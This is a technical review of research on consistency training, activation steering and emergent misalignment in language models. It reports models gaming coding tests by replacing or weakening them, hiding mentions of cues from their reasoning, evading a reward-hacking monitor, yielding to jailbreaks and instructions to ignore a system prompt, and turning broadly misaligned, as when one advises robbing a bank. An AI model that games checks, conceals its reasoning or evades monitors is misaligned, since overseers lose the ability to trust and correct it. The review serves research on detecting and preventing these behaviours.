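Han and colleagues tested OPCT on multiple-choice questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. Averaged over Qwen3-8B, Nemotron-30B and gpt-oss-20b, the models chose the suggested answer 15.4 percent of the time before training, 11.2 percent after BCT-style supervised training, and 8.1 percent after OPCT. Models choose some of these wrong answers even when nobody suggests them. Subtracting that baseline leaves an effect of the suggestion of 9.7 percentage points before training, 5.5 after supervised training and 2.4 after OPCT.

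One test question was about the causes of lung cancer, and the user added that a leading expert had chosen saturated fat. The supervised version of Qwen3-8B cited the study that links the disease to high doses of beta-carotene and called beta-carotene the best-supported answer, but then gave the expert's answer. The OPCT version cited the same study and answered correctly.

The researchers trained against jailbreaks using 100 harmful requests. On a fixed set of new jailbreaks, BCT and OPCT both kept the attack success rate to about 4 percent or less. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against each defended model, with up to 40 attempts per request. Against the untrained models, the attacker succeeded 97 percent of the time on average. In the results section, its success rate against BCT is about 12 percent on Qwen3-4B, 4 percent on Qwen3-8B and 5 percent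 on average over three models. Its success rate against OPCT is at most about 1 percent on any model. An appendix gives higher rates for BCT, of 17, 12 and 0 percent. According to the abstract, BCT withstood 87 percent of attacks, but according to the introduction, 87 percent of attacks succeeded, which is incompatible with both sets of results.

The same jailbreak training damaged other abilities, sometimes severely. The table shows accuracy on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and IFEval (following precise instructions).

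| Model | Training | GPQA-Diamond | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 40.9% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| | BCT | 39.4% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
| | OPCT | 43.4% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 57.1% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| | BCT | 16.7% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
| | OPCT | 37.9% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 62.6% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
| | BCT | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| | OPCT | 57.6% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

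The BCT version of gpt-oss-20b scored below the 25 percent expected from guessing on GPQA-Diamond, so it had largely stopped giving usable answers, and its perfect record against the attacker means little. BCT also used a learning rate ten times as high as OPCT's and made five to nine passes over the same 100 prompts with refusals as targets. A lower learning rate, fewer passes, or some ordinary instructions in the training data might have avoided much of the damage. OPCT also reduced scores, with Qwen3-8B losing 19 points on GPQA-Diamond and 22 on MATH-500, which is hard to describe as minimal.

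The same loss can also teach a model to use knowledge unprompted. In a third experiment, the teacher's prompt included a safety fact, such as the danger of whole cherry tomatoes for small children. The student's prompt contained only the request, such as one for a toddler's snack recipe. OPCT increased such warnings in unfamiliar domains more than supervised training did on two of three models, and about equally on the third.

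OPCT is slower because the student has to generate new answers throughout training. Three OPCT runs on sycophancy took about 48 hours in total, while six supervised runs took about 2.5 hours.

### Matching a rate instead of a response

A teacher model that is not shown the user's remark is unlikely to mention it. Training another model to write what this teacher would write discourages that model from mentioning the remark, whether or not the remark still affects its answer. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by constraining only how often an outcome occurs.

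The model answers both prompts many times. Let $T(y)$ be 1 if an answer matches the user's suggestion and 0 if it doesn't. Let $p'$ be the share of matching answers after the wrapped prompt, and $p$ the share after the clean one. Each answer to the wrapped prompt earns

$$r(y) = -(p' - p)\,\big(T(y) - p'\big)$$

If the rates are 0.6 and 0.2, an answer that follows the suggestion earns $-0.4 \times 0.4 = -0.16$, and any other answer earns $-0.4 \times (-0.6) = +0.24$. The average reward is zero, since 60 percent of the answers follow the suggestion and 40 percent don't. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then makes the suggested answer less common. If training overshoots and $p'$ falls to 0.1, the signs reverse, and following the suggestion earns +0.09. A model therefore can't do well by always rejecting the user's suggestion.

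Rate matching doesn't require a clean prompt either. A developer could take several versions of a task, such as translations, and pull their rates towards the average. BCT would fit poorly here because it would train the model to give the same text in every language.

Imran and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b on one kind of cue, an argument for a wrong answer that the user claims to have read somewhere. They tested the models on this cue and five others, using questions from the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam. BCT used 2,048 prompt pairs and 2,048 ordinary instructions. Rate matching used only 64 questions, but it sampled 128 answers to each version of each question, or 16,384 in all, and took roughly four times as much computation as BCT.

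On the cue in the training data, both methods made the models switch to the suggested answer less often, and BCT had the larger effect. On the other five cues, the two methods reduced switching equally on Llama. On gpt-oss-20b, rate matching reduced switching while BCT made no significant difference on average. BCT considerably increased switching on one cue, a conversation in which the assistant appears to have already given a wrong answer.

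More importantly, on questions where adding the cue switched the model to the suggested answer, both models mentioned the cue much less often after BCT, including cues that were not in the training data. After rate matching, mentions did not fall significantly for any new cue, and their average rose on gpt-oss-20b. Mentions of the trained cue did fall on gpt-oss-20b, so a reward on outcomes can still affect the reasoning. When the researchers ran BCT with clean prompts on both sides, mentions stayed near their original level, which rules out fine-tuning in general as the cause of the drop after BCT.

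Some of these switches must have happened by chance. The models answered at most 18 percent of the clean questions correctly, and the researchers sampled one answer per prompt, so an answer could change without influence from the cue. If training removes the genuine switches, chance switches make up more of the remainder, and mentions would fall without concealment. This can't fully explain the difference between the methods, because on Llama both reduced switching by about the same amount on new cues, but only BCT significantly reduced mentions. The measure also counts oblique references to a cue, which a real monitor might miss.

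### Loss site or fresh samples?

OPCT differs from BCT in whose text it uses and in the direction of the divergence. Rate matching also uses fresh text, but replaces the token target with an outcome. Neither experiment changes only one of these factors. Research on supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning comes closer to doing so, especially studies of forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new ones.

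*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B on science questions with four methods. Two used answers the model generated as it trained, and two used a fixed set of answers. In each pair, only one method also learned from wrong answers. The model forgot less when it trained on its current answers, and learning from wrong answers made little difference. One of the methods that used current answers was supervised fine-tuning on the correct ones, so a supervised loss can have the same advantage as reinforcement learning if the current model generates the training text.

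Their explanation is that a task often has many good solutions, and on-policy training tends towards the one closest to the original model. Suppose a network must classify a handwritten digit as even or odd by naming any digit of the same parity. For an image of an even digit, it gives "4" a probability of 0.5, "2" a probability of 0.1, and odd digits a total of 0.4. Keeping only the correct answers and rescaling their probabilities gives 0.83 for "4" and 0.17 for "2", at a KL divergence of 0.51 from the original. Always answering "2", as fixed labels could train the network to do, is equally correct but has a divergence of 2.30.

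On a task of this kind, the forward KL from the original network to the trained one, measured on the new task, explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting. Distances between activations explained only 52 to 55 percent, perhaps because they include changes that hardly affect the output. In the language models, the same KL divergence explained 71 percent. Supervised training on the correct labels closest to the original network's predictions caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that fresh samples from the model help mainly by keeping it near its starting point.

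Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion about fresh text, although the link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on general-knowledge questions and measured its average score on other tasks, including safety tests. Supervised training on a larger model's answers raised accuracy on the questions by 11.1 points and lowered the average on other tasks by 38.5. GRPO raised accuracy by 14.6 points without lowering that average. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference in most cases.

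They also tested supervised training on correct answers that the model had written before training, much as BCT does, and the model still forgot a great deal. Writing new answers at the start of each pass through the data removed most of the problem. This takes much less compute than sampling at every step and would be easy to add to BCT. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies the idea to models that learn a series of tasks. Mixing in the model's own answers to earlier tasks, as up to a tenth of the data, cut the average drop in performance on those tasks from 13.9 points to 0.7 on Qwen2.5-7B.

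The evidence on generalisation to new tasks is less favourable to reinforcement learning. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning can match or beat reinforcement learning when the data are suitable. This challenges an influential 2025 claim that supervised fine-tuning memorises while reinforcement learning generalises, which Han and colleagues cite to explain BCT's weaknesses. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that some experiments stopped too early. After one pass over 20,480 worked mathematics solutions, Qwen3-14B had improved little on some unrelated tests and got worse on others. After eight passes, its score had risen from 37.5 to 55.1 percent in coding and from 44.1 to 63.3 percent in science. However, its safety declined. The model learned to justify answering harmful requests, for example by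 reasoning that the answer was "for educational purposes".

*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out another unfair comparison. Reinforcement learning usually trains on several answers per problem and supervised training on one. When both were given about the same total number of answers to mathematics problems, supervised training generalised to other kinds of reasoning as well as reinforcement learning did, even though most of its 138,000 answers were wrong. It did better than reinforcement learning when 90 percent of its training text came from a version of the same model already trained with reinforcement learning and 10 percent came from a stronger model. Supervised training still depended on reinforcement learning for its best data, which weakens the challenge to reinforcement learning. Some of the original gap may also have been due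 to format, since one supervised model scored 1.1 percent on MMLU-Pro, far below what guessing would achieve on a test with up to ten options per question.

Fresh text therefore probably accounts for much of OPCT's advantage in preserving abilities. It explains the mentions of cues less convincingly. OPCT also uses fresh text, but its teacher's prompt lacks the cue, so the teacher gives a low probability to any sentence about it. OPCT may therefore suppress mentions as BCT does. Han and colleagues did not measure whether it does. In one of their examples, gpt-oss-20b's output after OPCT still included the remark that the user wanted an argument for answer D and that D was wrong. Measuring mentions after OPCT would show whether rate matching preserves them because of its samples or because its loss doesn't constrain the wording.

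### Consistency in misaligned models

All these methods assume that the model behaves well on the clean prompt. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026; listed by ICML as *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment*) tested what happens when it doesn't. Africa and Mani fine-tuned open models to misbehave in one of four ways, producing 108 misaligned models, and then applied seven kinds of consistency training in 602 runs. Two of the seven were ACT and BCT. In the other five, the model produced its own training labels, for instance by revising a draft or choosing its most confident answer out of three.

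The table shows how often the misbehaviour rate fell across all methods, and by how many percentage points ACT and BCT changed the average rate. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that develops after training on a narrow set of bad examples, here risky financial advice. The spurious correlations here are misleading patterns in restaurant reviews.

| Misbehaviour | Runs in which it fell | ACT | BCT |
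|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlations | 50% | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 |

ACT and BCT moved three of the four behaviours in the same direction, so the type of misbehaviour mattered more here than whether the loss was on activations or tokens. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens erratic behaviour and strengthens stable behaviour. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of praise and agreement, but reward hacks varied widely.

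Fine-tuning the models on a single answer of their own to each prompt, without comparing or selecting answers, also made reward hacking and emergent misalignment rarer in most runs. Part of the improvement therefore did not come from consistency. This fine-tuning did not increase sycophancy, so the consistency methods seem to be responsible for that increase.

The result for ACT and BCT appears to contradict the earlier experiments, in which both reduced sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute this to their models already being sycophantic on clean prompts, which made the training targets sycophantic too. That explanation may be incomplete, because the clean prompt in their own example only tells the model to find the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and contains no opinion for it to agree with.

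Consistency training also made the models slightly more willing to answer harmful requests. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average score for harmful compliance rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and it rose in 489 of 494 runs. The increase in sycophancy depended heavily on earlier training, averaging 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama 3.1 and disappearing in the instruction-tuned versions. Africa and Mani advise developers to deal with sycophancy before consistency training and to repeat their safety tests afterwards.

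## Editing activations with a loss on outputs: representation fine-tuning and steering vectors

Consistency training changes a model's weights, wherever the loss is placed. A developer can instead leave the original weights unchanged and train a small module that alters activations while the model runs. The best-known method of this kind is representation fine-tuning (ReFT). Despite its name, *ReFT* (2024) trains its modules with the ordinary token loss of supervised fine-tuning, which does not measure the activations directly.

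### The LoReFT edit

The main version, LoReFT, replaces an activation $h$ with

$$\Phi(h) = h + R^\top(Wh + b - Rh)$$

If $h$ has $d$ numbers and the edit has rank $r$, then $R$ and $W$ are $r$ by $d$ matrices and $b$ has $r$ numbers. The rows of $R$ are perpendicular unit vectors, so $Rh$ gives the activation's coordinates along $r$ directions. $Wh + b$ gives the new values for those coordinates, and $R^\top$ turns the difference between the new and old values into a vector that the edit adds to $h$. The part of $h$ perpendicular to the $r$ directions stays the same. With $R = (1, 0)$, $W = (0, 0.5)$ and $b = -1$, the activation $(3, 4)$ has a coordinate of 3 along the row of $R$, the new value is $0.5 \times 4 - 1 = 1$, and the edited activation is $(1, 4)$.

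During training, the frozen model reads a prompt and a target response with the edit in place. The gradient of the loss on the response tokens passes back through the later layers to $R$, $W$ and $b$. LoReFT edits only a fixed number of positions at the start and end of the prompt, so it affects later response tokens only through attention.

For a layer with 4,096 dimensions and a rank of 4, $R$ and $W$ have 16,384 parameters each and $b$ has 4, for a total of 32,772. A rank-4 LoRA adapter on a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has 32,768. The two methods therefore train almost the same number of parameters per site at equal rank, so the 15- to 65-fold reduction relative to LoRA that *ReFT* reports must come from using fewer sites or lower ranks.

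LoReFT also resembles LoRA in form, but it adds its low-rank change to the residual stream instead of the output of a weight matrix. LoRA acts at every position, and developers can merge it into the weights. The residual stream has no weights to merge with, so LoReFT remains a separate step that adds a little computation at run time.

On eight tests of commonsense reasoning, Llama-3 8B averaged 86.6 percent with LoReFT and 80.8 percent with LoRA. But DoRA, a later variant of LoRA, reached 85.2 percent, so most of that gap can be closed without moving the edit from weights to activations. On arithmetic with written reasoning, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA scored lower with LoReFT (42.6 percent) than with LoRA (46.9 percent). *ReFT* suggests that LoReFT's edit has less effect as the response gets longer.

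### Steering vectors with and without a loss

A steering vector is a simpler edit, $h + \alpha w$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Researchers can get $w$ without any training. They collect text that shows a trait and text that doesn't, and subtract the average activations:

$$w = \operatorname{mean}(h^+) - \operatorname{mean}(h^-)$$

This is the difference-in-means method. Alternatively, they can start with an arbitrary vector and train it to make responses with the trait more likely:

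$$L(w) = -\sum_t \log p\big(y^+_t \mid x,\, y^+_{<t};\; h \leftarrow h + w\big)$$

The two vectors can differ a lot, because only training takes account of the vector's effect on the output. Suppose that activations with and without a trait differ by $(0.3, 3)$ on average, and that only the first coordinate affects the tokens that express the trait. To shift that coordinate by 3, a developer has to multiply the difference by 10, which also shifts the second coordinate by 30. In a middle layer, that second shift could disturb something unrelated. A trained vector could instead be $(3, 0)$.

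A preference loss compares a response that has the trait, $y^+$, with one that lacks it, $y^-$. Bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO), from 2024, adapts DPO in this way. It draws a random strength $\alpha$ between −1 and 1, adds $\alpha w$ to the activations, and minimises

$$L_{\text{BiPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\alpha\beta\left[\log\frac{p_{\alpha w}(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_{\alpha w}(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

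When $\alpha$ is negative, the preferred response is the one without the trait, so training makes the same vector strengthen the trait when added and weaken it when subtracted.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, argue that the reference model holds this loss back. A model almost never mentions the Golden Gate Bridge when it answers a programming question, and a loss that ties it to its original probabilities makes such a change harder. Their own method, RePS, drops the reference model from the comparison, divides each log-probability by the length of the response, and gives extra weight to a preferred response that the original model finds unlikely. For suppression, it trains with an edit that removes the part of the activation along $w$:

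$$h - \frac{\max(0,\; h \cdot w)}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

### A constant vector as a change of bias

A linear layer computes $Wv + c$, where $c$ is its bias. Adding $w$ to the result gives $Wv + (c + w)$, which is the same as changing the bias by $w$. A steering vector added after a block, at every position and with a fixed strength, is therefore equivalent to a change in the output bias of the block's MLP. This holds only if the MLP's output is added directly to the residual stream. The Gemma 2 models in many of the tests below rescale that output first, so the equivalence is not exact for them. It also doesn't hold for a vector added only to the prompt, because a bias applies at every position.

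Adding a constant vector moves every activation by the same amount. Suppose the coordinate for refusal is 1 on a harmful request and −1 on a harmless one, and a developer wants 3 and −3. No constant shift can do this, because the difference between the two coordinates stays at 2. The shift may still affect the two answers differently because later layers are non-linear, but the developer has little control over how. LoReFT can triple the coordinate by setting $W = 3R$ and $b = 0$.

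Adding a constant vector is a special case of LoReFT, since the edit reduces to $h + R^\top b$ when $W = R$. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains an edit, called PSR, to imitate a prompt's effect on a model's activations. PSR falls between a constant vector and LoReFT because it uses a single direction but varies its strength from token to token.

### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning on the same tasks

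*From Weights to Activations* (2026) points out that researchers mostly compare steering methods with each other or with prompting, and seldom with fine-tuning. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared all three. The task was to make Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters work 500 concepts into their answers to unrelated instructions. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives zero.

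Prompting averaged 0.89, LoReFT 0.74, LoRA 0.62 and difference-in-means 0.24. The difference-in-means vectors were among the best at detecting the same concepts in text, so a direction that detects a concept well can still be poor at producing it.

A vector trained with the token loss scored only 0.03, apparently largely because of the training recipe. Wu, Yu and colleagues trained vectors with the same type of loss on the same models and layers, but varied the vector's strength during training and searched much more thoroughly for good settings. Their vectors averaged 0.65. Similarly, steering with sparse-autoencoder features scored 0.17 in *AxBench*, but *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) brought it close to the level of LoRA by using supervision to select and label the features.

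Its overall score also leaves out most of what steering might damage. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on the two Gemma 2 models and measured eleven side effects, including changes in mathematics, general knowledge, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. No steering method beat prompting at expressing the concepts without also causing larger side effects on average. The result hardly depended on how the eleven measures were weighted, unless a few measures dominated.

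The table shows changes from the original 2-billion-parameter model, on scales from 0 to 2. The last column gives the share of the overall improvement that remained when the instructions were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English.

| Method | Concept, gain | Relevance, loss | Fluency, loss | Improvement kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
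| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 79% |
| PSR at all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| Vector, RePS loss | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 57% |
| Vector, token loss | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 57% |
| Vector, difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

An answer that has to bring in an unrelated concept will inevitably become less relevant, but it has less reason to become less fluent. The difference-in-means vector reduced fluency almost as much as the vector trained with the token loss, while producing less than half as much of the concept. Its main advantage is that it kept a relatively large share of its full effect with only a handful of examples, whereas LoRA and PSR needed more data.

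Side effects are also hard to predict from the steering vectors. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours changed the others in three models. The similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23 percent of the effect of one behaviour on another. Sometimes steering behaviour A strengthened behaviour B, while steering B weakened A. No symmetric measure of similarity could predict this difference.

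Steering outperforms prompting on some tasks. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could judge an argument by its logic when the content conflicted with common beliefs. On a measure of accuracy that penalises bias towards those beliefs, Gemma 2 9B scored 98.3 with steering, 98.8 with supervised fine-tuning and 69.9 with a prompt to reason step by step. Fluency was maintained at moderate steering strengths but deteriorated at high ones.

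Steering can also keep working when a user tries to override it. Wu, Yu and colleagues tried to stop models from showing certain traits, using either a system prompt or a steering vector of negative strength. When users did not try to override the instruction, the prompt worked better, scoring 1.26 out of 2 on Gemma 3 27B against 1.03 for a RePS vector. They then tested 20 stricter rules with users who told the model to ignore its system prompt. On the same model, the prompt scored 0.28, while the vector, which users have no direct way to switch off, scored 0.73. The prompt's score fell as models got larger, probably because larger models also follow the user's instructions better.

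When the attack instead filled the context with examples of rule-breaking, a system prompt placed after the user's message did about as well as the vector. That placement made the model more likely to reveal the system prompt.

### The same loss with different edits

Most of these comparisons change the loss, the edit and the training recipe at once. Wu, Yu and colleagues come closer to separating them by training vectors, LoRA and LoReFT with both the token loss and RePS. The table gives overall *AxBench* scores, averaged over two layers or sets of layers for the smaller models.

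| Edit | Loss | 2B | 9B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | None | 0.71 | 1.07 | 1.49 | 1.55 |
| Vector | Token | 0.62 | 0.68 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| Vector | RePS | 0.68 | 0.76 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| LoRA | Token | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| LoRA | RePS | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| LoReFT | Token | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| LoReFT | RePS | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.44 |

BiPO, the older preference loss, gave vectors a score of only about 0.2 on the two smaller models. Scores under the token loss and RePS differed by less than 0.1 in every case but one. Changing the edit under the same loss affected scores more, and the ranking of the edits reversed with model size. The constant vector was the weakest edit on the smallest model and the strongest on the two largest.

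LoReFT can represent any constant vector at the positions it edits, so the results don't show that large models need simpler edits. The gap must come from how LoReFT was trained or where it was applied. The vector acts on response tokens as well as the prompt, and the two larger models could write up to 768 tokens, compared with 128 for the smaller ones. If the effect of editing the prompt fades over a long response, LoReFT was at a disadvantage. LoRA and LoReFT also had a rank of 4 and acted at four layers, while the vector acted at one. The researchers say a more thorough search for settings might have improved both LoRA and LoReFT.

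Yang and colleagues' LoRA and LoReFT runs on the 2-billion-parameter model are better matched. Both used the token loss, the same examples, rank 4, the same four layers, the same learning rate and the same number of passes. LoRA changed a weight matrix in the attention block, and LoReFT changed the residual stream at some of the prompt positions. LoReFT gained 0.13 more than LoRA on the concept and lost 0.12 more on relevance, while fluency fell by almost the same amount in both. Fluency fell about ten times as much for the constant vector trained with a token loss, although that vector also had a different recipe, with three passes over the data instead of 24.

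*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why weight edits and activation edits can behave alike. To first order in the change, an edit just before an MLP can reproduce the effect of changing the MLP's input matrices, but not its output matrix. An edit after the MLP can reproduce both, and an edit after the whole block can also reproduce changes in attention.

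The match is only partial. For example, a block that computes $x + \max(0, x)$ has a slope of 1 for negative inputs and 2 for positive ones. Changing the MLP's output weight alters only the second slope, while multiplying the block's output by a constant alters both but keeps their ratio at 1 to 2. Producing $3x$ requires both changes, setting the output weight to zero and tripling the block's output. In a complete network, other layers may make up for what one block can't compute.

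Adila and colleagues used the token loss to train their own edit, $h + W_2 W_1 h$, applied after every block, and tested it on six reasoning tasks. The figures are average differences from full fine-tuning, in percentage points.

| Model | LoRA | ReFT at every layer | Edit after every block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.2 | −6.5 | −0.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −1.7 | −10.9 | −0.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | +0.8 | −4.7 | −0.9 |

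LoRA was better than the new edit on Qwen3 4B, although the abstract describes the new edit as consistently better. In these tests, the design of the activation edit mattered more than the choice between editing weights and editing activations. The two activation edits had the same number of parameters but differed by 4 to 10 points, while the better one stayed within about 2 points of LoRA.

The new edit also worked with an output-level reward. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO on school mathematics solved 84.7 percent of problems using the edit after every block, compared with 81.5 percent using LoRA.

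When the loss is in the same place, the evidence gives no general reason to prefer editing activations over editing weights. How the edit depends on its input, which positions it covers and how carefully it is trained all seem to matter more. This evidence comes from reasoning tasks and from inserting concepts into text, so a matched comparison on refusal or honesty could give a different result.

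### Choosing which weights learn from each answer

A developer can also keep the reward and the trainable modules the same and decide, answer by answer, which weights receive the gradient. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, use this idea when a monitor catches some reward hacks but misses others. Their method, GRAFT, adds two small adapters to every MLP, called "retain" and "forget". Let $m$ be 1 if the monitor flags an answer and 0 otherwise, and let $\ell$ be the GRPO loss for that answer. The two adapters receive the gradients

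$$g_{\text{retain}} = (1-m)\,\nabla_{\theta_R}\ell, \qquad g_{\text{forget}} = (1+m)\,\nabla_{\theta_F}\ell$$

Unflagged answers train both adapters, and flagged answers train only the forget adapter, with twice the usual gradient. Both adapters are active while the model writes its answers. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter. The monitor's verdict doesn't affect the reward for these answers, so training doesn't reward the model for avoiding detection. The researchers also trained the retain adapter alone on separate coding problems without known hacks, because the model would otherwise never train without the forget adapter, which is how developers deploy it.

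In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to solve arithmetic puzzles in code and return the test that checked its solution. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by removing a rule from the test, or by substituting an easier puzzle. The monitor detected only the first of these cheats.

When the researchers penalized flagged answers, the model stopped using trivial tests but removed the rule in about 26 percent of its answers, and the monitor would have detected no hacking. With GRAFT, the model used trivial tests in up to 38 percent of answers while both adapters were active, and hacking of every kind fell to nearly zero when the researchers deleted the forget adapter. On a version of the task that didn't allow cheating, the remaining model's success rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

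To isolate the effect of routing, a control run used the same reward and both adapters but trained both adapters on every answer. Deleting one adapter afterwards left a hack rate of about 22 percent. The unflagged kinds of cheating never took hold during GRAFT training, apparently because the model was already earning its reward with trivial tests and had less to gain from other hacks.

This can't explain a second result, because there the training text was fixed. Ward and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recorded coding sessions, half of which contained hacks, and labelled only a fifth of those hacks. They then tested the model on 99 new tasks with a prompt that told it to cheat. The GRAFT model never cheated, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated about 30 percent of the time and one trained without routing about 80 percent. The forget adapter may have learned features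 common to labelled and unlabelled hacks, but the evidence for that is weak. Each method was run only once. Without the prompt to cheat, the model trained without routing also rarely cheated, and it solved more tasks than the GRAFT model.

Ward and colleagues chose reinforcement learning tasks in which a penalty teaches the model to evade the monitor, so their results don't show how often that happens in ordinary training. Routing can also fail if the model with both adapters finds only hacks, because it then never samples an honest solution to learn from. Unflagged honest answers train both adapters, so deleting one may remove useful skills. In two of six toy tasks with a much smaller model, leaving out the retain adapter's separate practice reduced performance on the real task to almost zero.

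## Why training on narrow data changes broad traits, and what activation-level measures do about it

Gradient routing requires labels for at least some of the bad examples. Unlabelled bad examples can do damage far outside their own subject. A model trained to write insecure code may start to praise dictators and recommend crimes, although its training examples mention neither. This is called *emergent misalignment*, and Africa and Mani produced it with risky financial advice.

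### The original experiment and later ones

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. A judge model then scored the fine-tuned model's answers to unrelated questions, such as how to make a quick buck, from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Coherent answers with an alignment score below 30 counted as misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original misalignment rates as 20 percent on eight selected questions and 6 percent on 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance.

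*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls from that experiment. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had users request it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security. Neither control made the model broadly misaligned on the standard questions. The second is more informative because the loss covered the same answers as in the main experiment, so changing only the requests was enough to change what the model learned.

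Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found stronger effects from training on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o told a user who needed money to rob a bank. The effect also appeared when they used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini for wrong answers, so it does not depend on a token loss. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised the rate of misaligned answers in Llama-3.3-70B from zero to 40.7 percent.

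Measured rates of misalignment are fragile. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that they shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that they can partly reflect a general loss of ability. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but that this apparent cure was mainly due to differences in response length. Nadaf found that Qwen2.5-14B gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time after training on the educational version, the reverse of the original result. Broad misalignment has appeared in too many models to be an accident of one dataset, but differences of a few percentage points between training methods mean little.

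### Why the broad change can be easier to learn

A small model shows how a narrow lesson can spread. Suppose a score of −6 gives reckless advice a probability of 0.25 percent, and training on reckless medical answers has to raise that score by 5 on medical questions. The model can make a general change $b$, which affects every question, or a narrow change $w$, which works through a feature $s$ that is 0.5 on medical questions and 0 on all others:

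$$\text{score} = -6 + b + s\,w$$

Both changes start at zero, and the gradient for $w$ is half the gradient for $b$ because $s$ is 0.5. By the time the score has risen by 5, $b$ is 4 and $w$ is 2. The model now gives reckless advice on 27 percent of medical questions and 12 percent of all others. The training data contain only medical questions, so the loss never penalises $b$. With a stronger medical feature, say $s = 2$, $b$ would reach only 1 and the rate on other questions would be 0.7 percent.

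Real models seem to behave somewhat like this. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that becoming generally misaligned takes a smaller weight change than becoming narrowly misaligned and is a more stable solution. Soligo and colleagues could suppress the spread of misalignment with a KL penalty, but the spread returned after a little training without it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for an alternative, but found no strong run that fitted the narrow data equally well and was better aligned elsewhere.

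But ordinary training sometimes does find a narrow solution. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code. With a rank-32 LoRA adapter, 3.4 percent of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3 percent after full fine-tuning. In single runs at different ranks, the rate fell from 10.4 percent at rank 1 to 1.3 percent at rank 64. They suggest that a small adapter lacks the capacity for a narrow solution, so it uses a general persona that the model already has. Higher-rank adapters also fitted the data more closely, so rank may not be the only cause. The explanation also has limits, since full fine-tuning on bad medical advice still gave 22 percent, and rank made little difference in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models.

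### Evidence for a persona inside the model

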